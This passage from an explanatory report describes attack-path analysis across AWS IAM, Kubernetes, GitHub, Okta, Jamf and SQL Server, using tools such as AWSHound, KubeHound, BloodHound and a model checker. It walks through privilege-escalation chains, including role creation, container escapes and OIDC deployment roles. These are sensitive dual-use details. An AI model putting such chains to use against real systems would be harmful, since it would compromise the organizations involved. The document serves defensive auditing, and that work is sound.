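Write-then-execute edges can also lead from one account to another. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes an automated build system in a development account. The system can't administer production, but it can change a Lambda function with a more powerful role. That role can assume a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production:

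build system → function → function's role → deployment role → production

No single policy in this scenario gives the development account access to production.

### How AWSHound evaluates a permission

SpecterOps released AWSHound, a free AWS collector for BloodHound, in August 2026. It reads the configuration of an account or organization, evaluates the policies offline and produces a graph that BloodHound can search. PMapper's nodes are users and roles, so a Lambda function appears only as the reason for an edge. AWSHound also has nodes for functions, virtual machines, storage buckets and encryption keys. In AWSHound's graph, Dana's route to Backup has two edges, one for changing the function's code and another for the role that the function runs as.

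AWS has its own policy simulator, but each call to it tests one action by one principal in one account. To build a graph, AWSHound must settle the same question for every relevant combination. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes how it works out what a principal's own side of the request permits:

1. It gathers every "allow" from the principal's own policies and from those of its groups. One matching allow is enough at this stage.
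2. It applies the principal's permissions boundary, if there is one. A permissions boundary is a policy that limits what a principal can do but grants nothing. An action must appear in both the boundary and the principal's other policies.
3. It applies the organization's policies in the same way. These can sit at several levels of the hierarchy, and an action has to be allowed at every level above the account as well as in the account itself.
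4. It removes anything that one of these policies denies.

The result still has to be combined with the policy on the resource. How AWS combines them depends on the service, and AWSHound has a separate rule for each.

| Service | Request from the same account | Request from another account |
|---|---|---|
| Role assumption | The principal's policies and the trust policy must both allow it | Both must allow it |
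| S3 (file storage) | Either the principal's policies or the bucket policy must allow it | Both must allow it |
| Lambda | Either the principal's policies or the function's policy must allow it | Both must allow it |
| EC2 (virtual machines), SSM (remote management), CloudFormation, EKS (Kubernetes) | The principal's policies must allow it | AWSHound draws no edge |
| KMS (encryption keys) | The key's policy may decide alone, or leave the decision to the principal's policies | AWSHound draws no edge |

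Either a user's own policies or the resource's policy can grant access within an AWS account, but both must allow access across accounts, and this difference can add or remove an edge. Suppose a bucket's policy lets Dana read it, but none of her own policies mention storage. If she and the bucket are in the same account, she can read it, and a tool that examined only her policies would miss that edge. If they are in different accounts, she can't read it until an administrator of her own account also allows it.

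AWSHound checks access to an encryption key in a different order. It starts with the key's own policy, and a direct match there decides the request. If the key's policy gives authority to the account as a whole, the principal's policies can allow or deny the request. AWSHound then looks for "grants", which are separate permissions to perform certain operations with that key.

SpecterOps works through the example of a role called `ci-deploy-role`, which an automated system uses to deploy software. The role's policy allows three actions on every resource in the account, but the role also has a permissions boundary:

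| Action | Role's policy | Permissions boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lambda:CreateFunction` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `iam:PassRole` | Allowed | Not mentioned | Refused |
| Two logging actions | Not mentioned | Allowed | Refused |

The boundary omits `iam:PassRole`, so AWS doesn't let `ci-deploy-role` pass any role. A tool that checked only the role's policy would wrongly report that `ci-deploy-role` can create a function that runs as `lambda-admin-role`, a more powerful role in the same account, and so gain its permissions. AWSHound draws no edge for this route. Neither the policy nor the boundary contains a "deny", so searching for one wouldn't reveal that the route is blocked. A policy on another resource couldn't restore the permission, because only an identity-based policy can grant `iam:PassRole`.

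The boundary removes only the route through a new function. `ci-deploy-role` can still change the code of every function in the account. If one of those functions already runs as `lambda-admin-role`, the deployment system can gain that role by changing the function's code, provided the function then runs. To close both routes, an administrator would also have to limit which functions `ci-deploy-role` can update.

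Policies can also depend on facts known only when a request is made, such as the caller's network address. When those facts are unavailable, AWSHound generally assumes they favor the attacker, so some of its paths are candidates that an auditor has to check.

### Why most edges don't lead anywhere

Only 36 of AWSHound's 156 kinds of edge are traversable. The other 120 are there for reference, like the non-traversable edges in Active Directory.

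The edge `AWS_Trusts`, for example, records that a role's trust policy accepts a principal. It isn't traversable, because the principal might still lack permission to assume the role. When the trust policy and the principal's permissions both allow the request, AWSHound adds the traversable edge `AWS_CanAssumeRole`. It keeps `AWS_Trusts` too, because an auditor may want a list of every role that trusts an outside company, even if nobody there can currently use the role. An edge showing that a role has a certain policy is also non-traversable, because a boundary may cancel what the policy grants.

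Edges to encryption keys are non-traversable because a key lets its user read data but doesn't provide another identity to continue from. AWSHound also treats permission to read a stored secret as the end of a path. A secret can contain a password for another identity, but AWSHound never collects the contents, so it can't add an edge to that identity.

SpecterOps classifies the edge from a container to its contents as traversable in AWS, though not in Active Directory. Several AWSHound edges end at an account, which means the attacker can become its administrator. The search has to continue from the account to its contents to find the particular databases and buckets that the attacker can then reach.

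Many of those edges into an account are composite edges. Consider three permissions:

- **`iam:CreateRole`** lets an intruder create a role, but the new role has no permissions.
- **`iam:AttachRolePolicy`** lets an intruder give a role more permissions, which helps only if the intruder can use that role.
- **`sts:AssumeRole`** lets an intruder use a role, but only one that trusts them.

An intruder with all three can create a role that trusts them, give it the standard administrator policy and then assume it. The account doesn't need to have a powerful role beforehand. AWSHound represents the whole sequence as one traversable edge, `AWS_CanCreateAndAssumeAdminRole`, from the principal to the account, and stores the policies that granted each step with the edge.

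The new role isn't a node in the graph, because it didn't exist when AWSHound took its snapshot. Instead, AWSHound recognizes in advance a few cases where creating something leads to control, and draws the result as an edge between existing nodes.

SpecterOps built a demonstration organization in which these edges form a long path. It starts with a user in a development account who can change the code of one Lambda function. The function's role can run commands on a virtual machine, and the machine's role can assume a role in a staging account. The path then continues through production to the management account, where a composite edge makes the intruder an administrator.

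The staging role accepts only callers who supply a certain identifier, and AWSHound records this condition on the edge. The machine's role can read the stored secret that contains the identifier. But AWSHound doesn't collect secrets, so a person has to connect the secret to the condition.

### Searching over changes instead of nodes

Shevrin and Margalit (2023) take a different approach to the same problem in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*. They describe the whole organization as a set of true-or-false variables that change as an attacker acts. Model checking searches all the states such a system can reach for one that violates a requirement.

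In this model, a state records the organization's resources and policies and the principals whose credentials the attacker has obtained. Actions change the state. For example, assuming a role adds it to those principals, and changing a function's code means that running the function will add the function's role.

The model represents each policy as original, updated or deleted, because it can't cover every text an attacker might write into one. Shevrin and Margalit assume that an attacker who can update a policy will make it as permissive as possible, and that a deleted policy neither allows nor denies anything.

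AWS must also permit each action. Shevrin and Margalit turned AWS's rules into a formula, which in simplified form is:

allowed = no policy denies it
AND organization allows
AND [(same account AND resource allows) OR (principal allows AND boundary allows)]
AND (same account OR resource allows)

Within one account, a resource's policy can allow a request by itself. Between accounts, the last line requires the resource's policy to allow the request, and the line above it also requires the principal's policies and boundary to allow it. The formula allows too much in at least one case. According to AWS (2025), when a resource's policy grants access to a role by name, a permissions boundary still limits that role, but it doesn't limit a user named in the same way.

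To look for an attack with *k* steps, the program builds one large formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Target(sₖ)

Here ∧ means "and". The formula is true if s₀ describes the real organization, each later state follows from the one before by an action that AWS would permit, and sₖ reaches the target. A program called a solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe the attack. If there are none, the program tries again with one more step. An auditor can also leave the starting principal unspecified, and the solver will then search for principals that could reach the target.

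In their example, a storage bucket called `classified` has a policy that lets only roles whose names begin with `dept1/` read its contents. An attacker controls a role called `dept2/Admin`. That role can create and change other roles whose names begin with `dept2/`, but its policy explicitly prevents it from changing itself. The attacker gets into the bucket in five steps:

1. Create a new role whose name begins with `dept2/`.
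2. Give the new role permission to do anything with storage.
3. Assume the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy, which still denies access to every role outside `dept1/`.
5. Read the bucket.

The attacker needs a role that doesn't exist at the start and must also remove an existing denial. An ordinary edge drawn from the original policies would show neither change. AWSHound's composite edge covers the common case in which an attacker creates an administrator, and its edges from an account to its contents are based on the assumption that an administrator can remove most obstacles inside the account. The model checker can find the combination without anyone identifying it beforehand, as long as the model includes the individual actions.

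Some changes are harder to represent as edges. AWS keeps at most five versions of a policy, so an attacker may have to delete one before adding another. The deletion gains the attacker nothing except room for the new version. Renaming a user may also bring that user under a policy that applies to names with a certain prefix.

An attacker may have to give up one permission to gain a better one, for example by attaching a policy that allows one action and denies another. A graph search treats every edge as still usable when the attacker reaches it, but Shevrin and Margalit's model rechecks the permissions at each step.

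The model also lets an attacker combine permissions from different principals. Suppose an intruder controls one role that can create roles and give them permissions, and another that can assume those roles. The intruder can use the first to create an administrator role and the second to assume it. AWSHound evaluates each principal's permissions separately, so neither role would get the composite edge from its own permissions. The model checker keeps track of both sets of credentials and can use either at each step.

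This flexibility slows the search. Shevrin and Margalit tested their program on an ordinary laptop, using data from a large financial institution with nearly 100 AWS accounts. They planted attacks of one to five steps in single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, and the program found each one in less than 40 seconds. It was slower across accounts, taking 26 seconds to find a two-step attack among five accounts, 63 seconds among ten and 389 seconds among 80. The paper's abstract reports a time of under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts", but the searches among ten and 80 accounts both took longer than that.

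Shevrin and Margalit got these times only by simplifying how the program handled names. A policy might apply to every role whose name begins with `dept1/`, and the solver could in principle try any possible name. All that matters about a name is which patterns in the policies it matches, so they replaced each name with a list of true-or-false values, one for each pattern. A version of the program that kept the names as text failed to find any of the five-step attacks within 20 minutes.

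For comparison, SpecterOps reports that AWSHound processed an organization with more than 500 accounts in about 15 minutes, producing roughly 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. The tests used different data and measured different tasks, so the times don't show which program is faster. But BloodHound can reuse a finished graph for many searches, while the model checker must solve a new set of formulas for each target.

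Shevrin and Margalit also gave the program to the institution's cloud security team, which used it on policies that hadn't yet gone into production. The team submitted 141 requests, each to find who could reach a certain target in one account. The program found at least one route for 99 of them. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Only two routes had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimated that about half of all findings needed fixing.

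For the other 42 requests, the program searched up to ten steps and found no attack. Shevrin and Margalit judged those targets unreachable, but they had left out the part of the method that can rule out longer attacks, so the results didn't prove it.

In one case, someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing all the account numbers. The policy was supposed to deny certain actions to a role whose name existed in both accounts. The denial still referred to the role in the original account, so it didn't affect the one in the new account, and the program found attacks that used those actions.

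## How Kubernetes permissions and container escapes become edges

Most edges in an AWS graph come from policies. Kubernetes, the dominant system for running programs across a group of machines, has its own permissions, but some of its edges depend on which machine a program runs on.

### Clusters, pods and service accounts

A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and kept apart from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, each of which holds one or more containers that always run on the same machine. Each machine is called a node, and the whole group is called a cluster. In KubeHound, an attack-path tool for Kubernetes, the points in the graph are called "vertices" to avoid confusion with these nodes.

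An administrator usually asks for a set number of pods, such as three copies of a website, and Kubernetes creates them and replaces any that fail. A component called the scheduler chooses a node for each pod. Requests to read or change the cluster go to the API server, which checks the sender's permissions.

Programs in pods also send such requests, using an identity called a service account. Every pod has one (Viossat, 2024, *Getting ahead of the schedule*), and Kubernetes usually places a token for the account inside the pod. An intruder who takes over the pod can use that token, so a graph needs an acts-as edge from the pod to its service account.

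Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what each identity may do. A role is a list of permissions, each of which pairs a verb, such as "get" or "create", with a kind of object, such as pods. A role has no effect until a binding attaches it to users, groups or service accounts. Kubernetes divides most objects into namespaces, often one for each team or application, and a binding can apply a role in a single namespace or throughout the cluster. The `cluster-admin` role allows everything.

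RBAC has no "deny" rules, as Terriac, Fox and Schweisguth (2024) note in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant(Dog)s*. An account's permissions are therefore the sum of what its roles grant, which makes them easier to work out than permissions in AWS.

### Permissions that lead to other identities

Some RBAC permissions give their holder much more than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns about these, among others:

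| Permission | What the holder gains |
|---|---|
| Create workloads in a namespace | The access of every service account in that namespace, and the secrets and storage that its pods can use |
| Get, list or watch secrets | The contents of those secrets, which may include passwords and tokens |
| Create service-account tokens | A working token for an existing service account |
| `bind` | The ability to attach a role that has permissions the holder lacks |
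| `escalate` | The ability to write a role that has permissions the holder lacks |
| `impersonate` | The access of another user |
| Get `nodes/proxy` | The ability to run commands in every pod on a node |

Whoever creates a pod chooses its service account, and RBAC has no equivalent of AWS's `iam:PassRole` to limit that choice. If Dana can create pods in the payroll namespace, where Backup is now a service account, she can create one that runs as Backup. She can also give her pod any secret in the namespace and read it from inside, even without permission to read secrets. If she can only change the programs in existing pods, she has a write-then-execute edge instead. The Kubernetes project advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust.

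Two of these permissions have especially misleading names. Permission to list secrets exposes their contents as well as their names. "Get" on `nodes/proxy` is enough to run commands, not just read data, and those commands bypass the cluster's audit log.

The verbs `bind` and `escalate` let their holders bypass a safeguard. Kubernetes normally stops people from creating or binding a role that has permissions they lack. Someone who can create cluster-wide bindings therefore can't use that permission alone to make themselves a cluster administrator, but they can if they also have `bind` on the `cluster-admin` role. A graph should represent the two permissions together as a composite edge, because an edge drawn from the first alone would create a false path.

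Red Hat's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) wrongly claims that an intruder could become a cluster administrator in one command by using a program that can create cluster-wide bindings. Kubernetes would refuse the command because the program lacks `bind`. But the program can also read every secret in the cluster, so the intruder could still succeed if one of them held an administrator's token.

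Red Hat is right about the larger problem, which is that scanners often check each object separately. The program's role looks harmless until someone connects it to the binding, the service account and the pod that uses them. Red Hat's own tool follows that chain:

pod → service account → binding → role → permissions

But that chain doesn't include the node on which the pod runs.

### From a container to its neighbors

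The containers on a node share its operating system, and only the system's settings keep them apart. Some programs, such as those that manage storage or networking, need looser settings. An intruder who takes over a container running one of these programs may be able to break out and control the node, which is called a container escape.

One kind of escape requires both that the container run as "privileged", which removes most of its restrictions, and that its pod can see the node's own processes. Other escapes rely on permission to load code into the operating system's kernel, or on access to a sensitive directory on the node. A kernel flaw can also allow an escape, but it wouldn't appear in the container's settings.

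Linux divides an administrator's special powers into "capabilities", and a cautious developer can remove them all from a container and restore only those the container needs. *KubeCap* (2026) found that only 29 of 150 open-source Kubernetes projects with containers had a configuration that removed all capabilities. The other 121 lacked this precaution, but an intruder couldn't necessarily escape from their containers, because the usual default capabilities don't allow an escape by themselves.

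An intruder who controls a node controls the pods on it, and can also act as their service accounts. Each node runs an agent called the kubelet, which starts pods and obtains their tokens. As Viossat describes, Kubernetes lets a kubelet request a token for a service account only if a pod on its node uses that account. To check this, Kubernetes searches a graph of nodes, pods and service accounts for a path, much as an attack-path tool does. The intruder can use the kubelet's credentials to make the same requests:

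accounts reachable from node N = the service account of every pod running on N

These edges resemble session edges in Active Directory because they depend on whose credentials are on the machine at the time. They also depend on a safeguard called NodeRestriction. Without it, a kubelet could create a pod that uses any service account in the cluster and then request that account's token, so one node would lead to every service account.

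### KubeHound

The monitoring company Datadog released KubeHound to find paths that combine permissions with escapes. Datadog's *KubeHound* (2023) describes a collector that reads a cluster's configuration from the API server and a program that turns the resulting snapshot into a graph. It has seven kinds of vertex:

- **Endpoints:** network addresses at which containers accept connections.
- **Containers, pods and nodes:** the programs and the machines they run on.
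- **Volumes:** storage that containers can use, including directories of the node.
- **Identities:** users, groups and service accounts.
- **Permission sets:** roles together with their bindings, so a role that nobody holds doesn't appear.

Every edge in KubeHound represents an attack, whereas BloodHound also has non-traversable edges. Terriac and colleagues listed 26 attacks in 2024. A container whose settings allow an escape has an edge to its node, and a node has edges to its pods and to their service accounts. An identity has edges to its permission sets, and a permission set that allows its holder to run commands in a pod has an edge to that pod.

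KubeHound calls a permission set a critical asset if it would let an intruder take over the cluster, as `cluster-admin` would. A query can start from all containers or only from endpoints, and return every path that ends at a critical asset. Datadog demonstrates this on a fictional cluster with 85 nodes and 1,982 containers. The query from containers returned 66,984 paths, too many to read. Many containers were copies of one another, so counting each container name once reduced the total to 771.

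Only 20 paths began at an endpoint that was open to the outside. Six of the cluster's 846 externally exposed services had such a path, and the shortest took four steps. Some of the paths used a container escape:

endpoint → container → node → identity → permission set

### Moving one pod

Suppose Dana's company runs its public website on node A. The website's service account has no permissions, but its container is privileged and its pod can see the node's processes. A program called Deployer, which installs software throughout the cluster, also runs on node A, and its service account has the `cluster-admin` role. KubeHound's edges would give this path:

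website endpoint → website container → node A → Deployer's account → `cluster-admin`

1. **Endpoint → container.** An intruder uses a flaw in the website to run a program in its container. KubeHound has no knowledge of the website's code, so this edge means only that the container is exposed.
2. **Container → node A.** The two settings allow the intruder to escape.
3. **Node A → Deployer's account.** Deployer's pod is on the same node, so the intruder can obtain its token.
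4. **Deployer's account → `cluster-admin`.** A binding gives the account that role, and the intruder now controls the cluster.

A graph of RBAC alone would show no path from the website's account. If an administrator moves Deployer to node B by deleting its pod and creating a new one there, the edge to Deployer's account starts at node B instead of node A. The path from the website then ends at node A, even though nobody has changed a role, a binding or the website. Any container on node B that allows an escape now leads to `cluster-admin`.

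The move may not last, because the scheduler could put Deployer's next pod back on node A. Viossat calls the set of nodes on which the placement rules allow a pod its "domain of feasibility". If the website's and Deployer's domains have no node in common, the scheduler can't put them together. An auditor who wants a result that remains valid after pods move can use these domains in place of the current locations:

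accounts reachable from node N = the service account of every pod whose domain includes N

This is the same kind of worst-case assumption that Dunagan and colleagues made when they ignored the times of logins.

The administrator needs two rules to keep the domains apart. An affinity rule can restrict Deployer to node B, but the website could still run there. A taint, which is a mark on a node that keeps out pods without a matching exception, can keep the website off node B, but with the taint alone, Deployer could still run on node A.

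Choosing where pods run doesn't help when a program has to run on every node. *KubeKeeper*, by Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis, describes this problem in CubeFS, a storage system that ran a pod on each node of a cluster. The pods' service account could read secrets, so control of any node could lead to an administrator's token. Removing that edge requires reducing the account's permissions or no longer running the pods.

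### How common these permissions are

CubeFS is one of many third-party applications that companies install in their clusters. Rostamipoor and colleagues scanned the configuration files of 498 such applications and found that 202 of them (40.6%) had permissions that could expose secrets. The sample consisted of 176 projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (an industry body), 65 applications used in cloud providers' Kubernetes services, and 257 others.

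| What the permissions allow | Applications |
|---|---|
| Reading secrets directly | 170 (34.1%) |
| Changing secrets | 100 (20.1%) |
| Creating or changing workloads | 159 (31.9%) |
| Changing nodes | 47 (9.4%) |
| At least one of these | 202 (40.6%) |

The list includes permission to change nodes because an intruder who controls one node can use that permission to make the others repel pods, which forces a pod with valuable credentials onto the intruder's node.

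The study describes these permissions as excessive, but it classified them by type without checking whether the application needed them. A certificate manager, for example, may have to read and write secrets. An intruder gains the same access either way, so the application's needs don't change which edges exist, but they do limit how many an administrator could remove. The study's scanner also turned on optional features to find the worst case, so a default installation may have fewer permissions.

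*EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for that. The tool analyzes the code in each pod to find which permissions it uses, then compares them with the permissions the pod requests. Among 108 Cloud Native Computing Foundation applications, it found 106 pods, spread over 50 applications, with unneeded permissions that an intruder could exploit. About 95% of its reports were correct.

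Gu and colleagues also argue that earlier research relied too heavily on container escapes, which they consider difficult in practice. The permissions they looked for are useful to an intruder who has taken over a single pod and can't escape from it. Some let the intruder take over a node through the API server and then reach the service accounts of every other pod on that node.

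## Joining identity providers, code platforms and business services in one graph

Active Directory, AWS and Kubernetes each have their own rules and often their own graphs, but the same people work in all of them. Dana's company creates her account in Active Directory and synchronizes it, password included, to Okta. Okta is an identity provider, a service that confirms employees' identities to other applications after they sign in once. One is GitHub, where the company keeps its source code. Dana maintains the nightly payroll job there, and GitHub installs each new version in AWS.

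Omar → Dana (Active Directory) → Dana (Okta) → Dana (GitHub) → payroll code → Backup (AWS)

Omar can still reset Dana's password in Active Directory. Okta then accepts the new password, so he can sign in to GitHub as Dana and change the payroll code. If Okta also requires a code from her phone, he needs that too. A graph of Active Directory ends at Dana's account there, while a graph of GitHub starts at her GitHub account and shows that she can change the payroll code, as expected for code she maintains. Both graphs are correct, but searching either one alone won't connect Omar to the payroll.

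Joining them affects many more people than Omar. Suppose that 300 nodes in Active Directory can reach Dana's account there, and that her GitHub account can reach 40 nodes, counting her own account in each total. If nothing else connects the two systems, linking her accounts adds 300 × 40 = 12,000 pairs in which one node can reach the other.

### OpenGraph

BloodHound originally covered Active Directory and later added Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. In July 2025, *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph* (McKernan, 2025) announced a format for adding data from any other system. The first sources were GitHub, the data platform Snowflake, the password manager 1Password and Microsoft's SQL Server.

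An OpenGraph file lists nodes and edges, and each edge has a start, an end and a kind. A collector converts a system's settings into this format. Anyone can write a collector and define new kinds of nodes and edges for it.

BloodHound checks the file's structure but can't check what an edge means, so the collector's author supplies a definition that lists the kinds and marks which ones are traversable. According to SpecterOps, without that definition BloodHound treats every edge as non-traversable and can't use it to find paths. Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, warns that OpenGraph "doesn't design your data model for you". Someone still has to work out which relations transfer control in each new system.

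An edge between two systems also has to connect the right node at each end. In SpecterOps's BloodHound, the collector can give either a node's unique identifier or properties such as a username, email address or hostname, in which case BloodHound looks for a node that has them.

Even when two accounts belong to the same person, control of one doesn't always give control of the other. BloodHound's GitHub extension has separate edges for correspondence and control. GH_MapsToUser records only that a corporate account and a GitHub account correspond, so it is non-traversable. GH_SyncedTo is traversable, and the collector creates it from SCIM data, the records that an identity provider uses to create and update accounts in other services. SpecterOps considers this a confirmed link that lets an intruder who controls the corporate account reach the GitHub account.

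That conclusion is safest where the identity provider fully manages the GitHub accounts. Some companies let employees use their own GitHub accounts, which have their own passwords, and add the company's sign-in as a further check. At those companies, an intruder with only Dana's Okta account might be unable to sign in to GitHub as her.

### From a repository to a cloud role

GitHub also runs programs, which is why it can connect one system to another. The main parts of BloodHound's model are:

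- **Repositories and branches:** a repository holds a project's files, and a branch is one line of development within it.
- **Workflows:** files in the repository that tell GitHub what to do automatically, such as testing or installing new code.
- **Jobs and steps:** a workflow consists of jobs, each of which runs on a machine called a runner. A job consists of steps, and each step runs a command or a ready-made action.
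- **Secrets:** stored values, such as passwords, that workflows can use.
- **Environments:** destinations such as "production", with rules about which branches may deploy to them and who must approve.
- **Deployment identities:** roles in AWS or identities in Azure that a job can use.

GitHub hides the value of a stored secret from people, but it must pass that value to any job that uses it. Anyone who can run their own commands in such a job can copy the secret. SpecterOps' *GH_HasSecret* therefore classifies the edge from a repository to its secrets as traversable.

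A deployment job can use an AWS role without a long-lived secret that someone could steal. Using a standard called OIDC, the job requests a signed token from GitHub that identifies where the job is running, such as the production environment of the payroll repository. AWS checks the token against the role's trust policy and returns temporary credentials. Anyone who can run a job that satisfies the policy can therefore use the role.

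In BloodHound's graph, Dana's route to Backup would look like this:

Dana (GitHub) → write role → main branch → production environment → Backup

Dana's role on the repository lets her change the main branch, that branch is allowed to deploy to the production environment, and Backup trusts jobs that run there. As with her script in the shared folder, the route depends on changing what another identity runs.

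Two of these edges are composite. GitHub can require a second person to approve changes to a branch, restrict who may write to it and exempt certain people from either rule, so BloodHound checks those settings before it draws the edge from the role to the branch. For environments, permission to approve deployments gives a person only a non-traversable edge, according to SpecterOps' *GH_CanDeployToEnvironment*, because deploying also requires the ability to supply the code. BloodHound adds a traversable edge if the same person can do both, unless GitHub forbids people to approve their own deployments. An intruder who controlled both Dana and an approver could still deploy, but the model doesn't cover two people acting together.

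SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) recounts an intrusion, first described by Google Cloud, that used both a secret and a deployment identity. The attackers controlled one GitHub account and used it to extract a service account's access token from a GitHub secret. They then used the service account to take over an AWS role through OIDC, which gave them access to the victim's production systems.

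**Access scope.** A personal access token is a credential that a program can use in place of a user's password. BloodHound uses GH_CanAccess edges to record what tokens, installed apps and deploy keys cover. If a token covers every repository in an organization, a single edge to a shared node represents them all. SpecterOps marks GH_CanAccess edges non-traversable because they represent the scope of access, not a direct attack path. A token that covers the payroll repository might only let its holder read bug reports. To reach Backup, an intruder would need a token that can change code and a branch from which that code will run.

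BloodHound's path search doesn't follow the edges linking workflows, jobs and steps, even though anyone who can rewrite a workflow controls all its jobs and steps. SpecterOps' pages for *GH_HasJob* and *GH_HasStep* describe these edges as traversable, but the schema entries on the same pages mark them as non-traversable, and the search uses the schema. SpecterOps no longer lists either edge in version 1.4.0 of the GitHub extension.

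An intruder who can edit a workflow doesn't need those links, because they can add a job that uses any secret available to the repository. Someone who controls only a running job has fewer options. For this case, version 1.4.0 has traversable edges from a job to the secrets it can read and to the environment for which it can request a token. Another edge runs from a company-owned runner to a job that may run on it, because whoever controls the runner may be able to intercept the job.

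These classifications change as SpecterOps revises its model. In version 1.2.3, recorded in SpecterOps' *Schema*, permission to add members to a team was traversable and administrator access to a repository was not. Version 1.4.0 reverses both. A company that upgraded could therefore gain some paths in its graph and lose others without changing anything on GitHub.

### Sign-in and managed computers

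Okta mainly controls sign-in. An Okta administrator may be able to reset a user's password or the second factor Okta requires, or add someone to a group that has access to an application. SpecterOps has an edge kind for each of these actions. An intruder who uses them mostly gains access outside Okta, to the applications the user can open.

SpecterOps marks the edge for synchronized users as non-traversable because it shows only that two systems keep linked accounts up to date. Copying Dana's name and job title from one directory to another doesn't let anyone sign in as her, but copying her password might, and BloodHound has a separate edge for that.

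Jamf manages computers, mostly Macs, and can run scripts on them. Anyone who can create a Jamf policy can run code on the computers it covers. Permission to edit scripts is not enough by itself, because a script may never run. If an active policy already runs one of those scripts repeatedly, BloodHound adds a composite edge, again of the write-then-execute kind.

Control of Okta can also give control of Jamf, and vice versa. If employees sign in to Jamf through Okta, whoever controls Okta can act as a Jamf administrator. If Okta's administrators use Macs that Jamf manages, whoever controls Jamf can run a script on one of those Macs while its owner is signed in to Okta. The company then has to protect both systems equally well, even if different teams run them.

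### A path through a database

ADPathFinder, a tool from the security-testing company NetSPI, searches a BloodHound graph for paths like these. An example path in NetSPI's *ADPathFinder* starts with a Windows user called J.REPORTER, passes through two SQL Server databases, and ends with control of a site in SCCM, Microsoft's system for managing Windows computers.

| Edge | How control passes | Whose rules apply |
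|---|---|---|
| MSSQL_HasLogin | J.REPORTER can sign in to a database server as the login `j.reporter` | From Windows to SQL Server |
| MSSQL_ExecuteAs | That login can act as another login, `ReportSvc` | SQL Server |
| MSSQL_Connect | `ReportSvc` can connect to the server `lab-sql01` | SQL Server |
| MSSQL_LinkedAsAdmin | `lab-sql01` has a link to the server `sccmdb`, with administrator rights there | SQL Server |
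| MSSQL_ExecuteOnHost | An administrator of that database server can run programs on its Windows machine | From SQL Server to Windows |
| SCCM_AssignAllPermissions | The machine can grant any permission in the SCCM site | From Windows to SCCM |

SQL Server keeps its own list of logins and decides what each may do. The first edge exists because SQL Server accepts J.REPORTER's Windows account as proof of identity for one of those logins. After that, Windows permissions no longer determine the route, so a Windows audit could show that J.REPORTER has an account, but not that the matching login can act as `ReportSvc`.

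The linked server is a stored connection that lets one database server send requests to another. An administrator may have set it up so that reports could combine data from both. The connection has administrator rights on `sccmdb`, so someone with limited access to `lab-sql01` can become an administrator there.

The path returns to Windows when the database server runs a program on its own machine under a Windows account called DA, a common abbreviation for "domain administrator". If the name is accurate, the intruder could already take over the domain. NetSPI's path continues into SCCM, where the machine's privileges give control of the site and therefore of the computers it manages.

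This path required data from three collectors. SharpHound, BloodHound's collector for Active Directory, provided the Windows data, MSSQLHound the database edges, and ConfigManBearPig the last edge. Their results connect only because the collectors identify machines consistently. The graph has one node for the database server `sccmdb.training.local` and another for the Windows machine SCCMDB.TRAINING.LOCAL. If ConfigManBearPig had attached its edge to a third node for the same machine, the search would have stopped one step before SCCM.

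### When the match is wrong

Names don't reliably identify people and machines. SQL Server can have logins with their own passwords, independent of Windows accounts. If `j.reporter` had been one of those, a tool that compared only names would still have drawn the first edge, and the whole path would have been false.

Email addresses are better, but a company may give a former employee's address to someone new. Suppose Dana Lee in accounting inherits an address that still appears on the GitHub account of an engineer who has left. A tool that matches by email would connect her to the engineer's repositories. Every route to her Active Directory account would then appear to lead to the source code too.

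A missed match hides routes on the same scale. If the technician Dana registered with GitHub under a private address, comparing email addresses would not connect her two accounts, and Omar's route to the payroll would be missing from the graph. Linking her corporate account to the wrong GitHub user adds a route that would fail and omits the one that works.

The safest match uses an identifier that one system assigned and the other stored. Cartography, another tool that maps such relations, links Okta users to AWS users this way. Its *Okta Schema* describes checking that AWS has recorded the user's Okta identifier. BloodHound can link a computer in Jamf to the same computer in Okta by its device identifier. For people in Jamf, it also has edges based on matching email addresses or names, and an auditor should check those edges before relying on a path that uses them.

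Secrets need the same care, because many repositories use the same names for them. If two repositories each have a secret called `DEPLOY_KEY`, matching by name alone would connect each repository's workflow to the other's secret. SpecterOps' *GH_UsesSecret* avoids this by also comparing the repository's identifier, or the organization's for a secret that several repositories share. Matching a secret that belongs to an environment also requires the environment's name. In some workflows that name is set only at run time, so BloodHound draws no edge to the environment's secret, even though the job may use it.

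## Finding paths, measuring exposure and choosing what to cut

An auditor with a finished graph needs to know what an intruder could reach, who could reach the most valuable systems, and which edges to remove first. A network with eight nodes is enough to illustrate all three questions. Three users, U1, U2 and U3, belong to a group, G. The group administers a machine, M, where an administrator, A, has logged in, and A controls the domain, D. A fourth user, U4, can reset A's password.

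U1, U2, U3 → G → M → A → D

U4 → A

A forward search finds a node's reachable authority. From U1 it finds G, M, A and D, so U1's blast radius, the size of that set, is four. U4's blast radius is only two, but those two nodes are the administrator and the domain.

A backward search starts at the target and follows the arrows in reverse. From D it finds A, then M and U4, then G, and finally U1, U2 and U3. These seven nodes can reach D, so D's exposure is seven. An auditor could get the same number by searching forward from every node, but this would repeat most of the work.

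A shortest-path search finds a route with the fewest edges between two nodes, such as the four-edge route from U1 to D. The auditor can check this route or show it to a colleague. The search doesn't measure how exposed D is, because cutting that route may leave many others.

### Choke points

An auditor who wants to reduce D's exposure could consider these edges:

| Edge removed | Nodes that can still reach D |
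|---|---|
| M → A | 2 (A and U4) |
| G → M | 3 (M, A and U4) |
| U4 → A | 6 (all except U4) |

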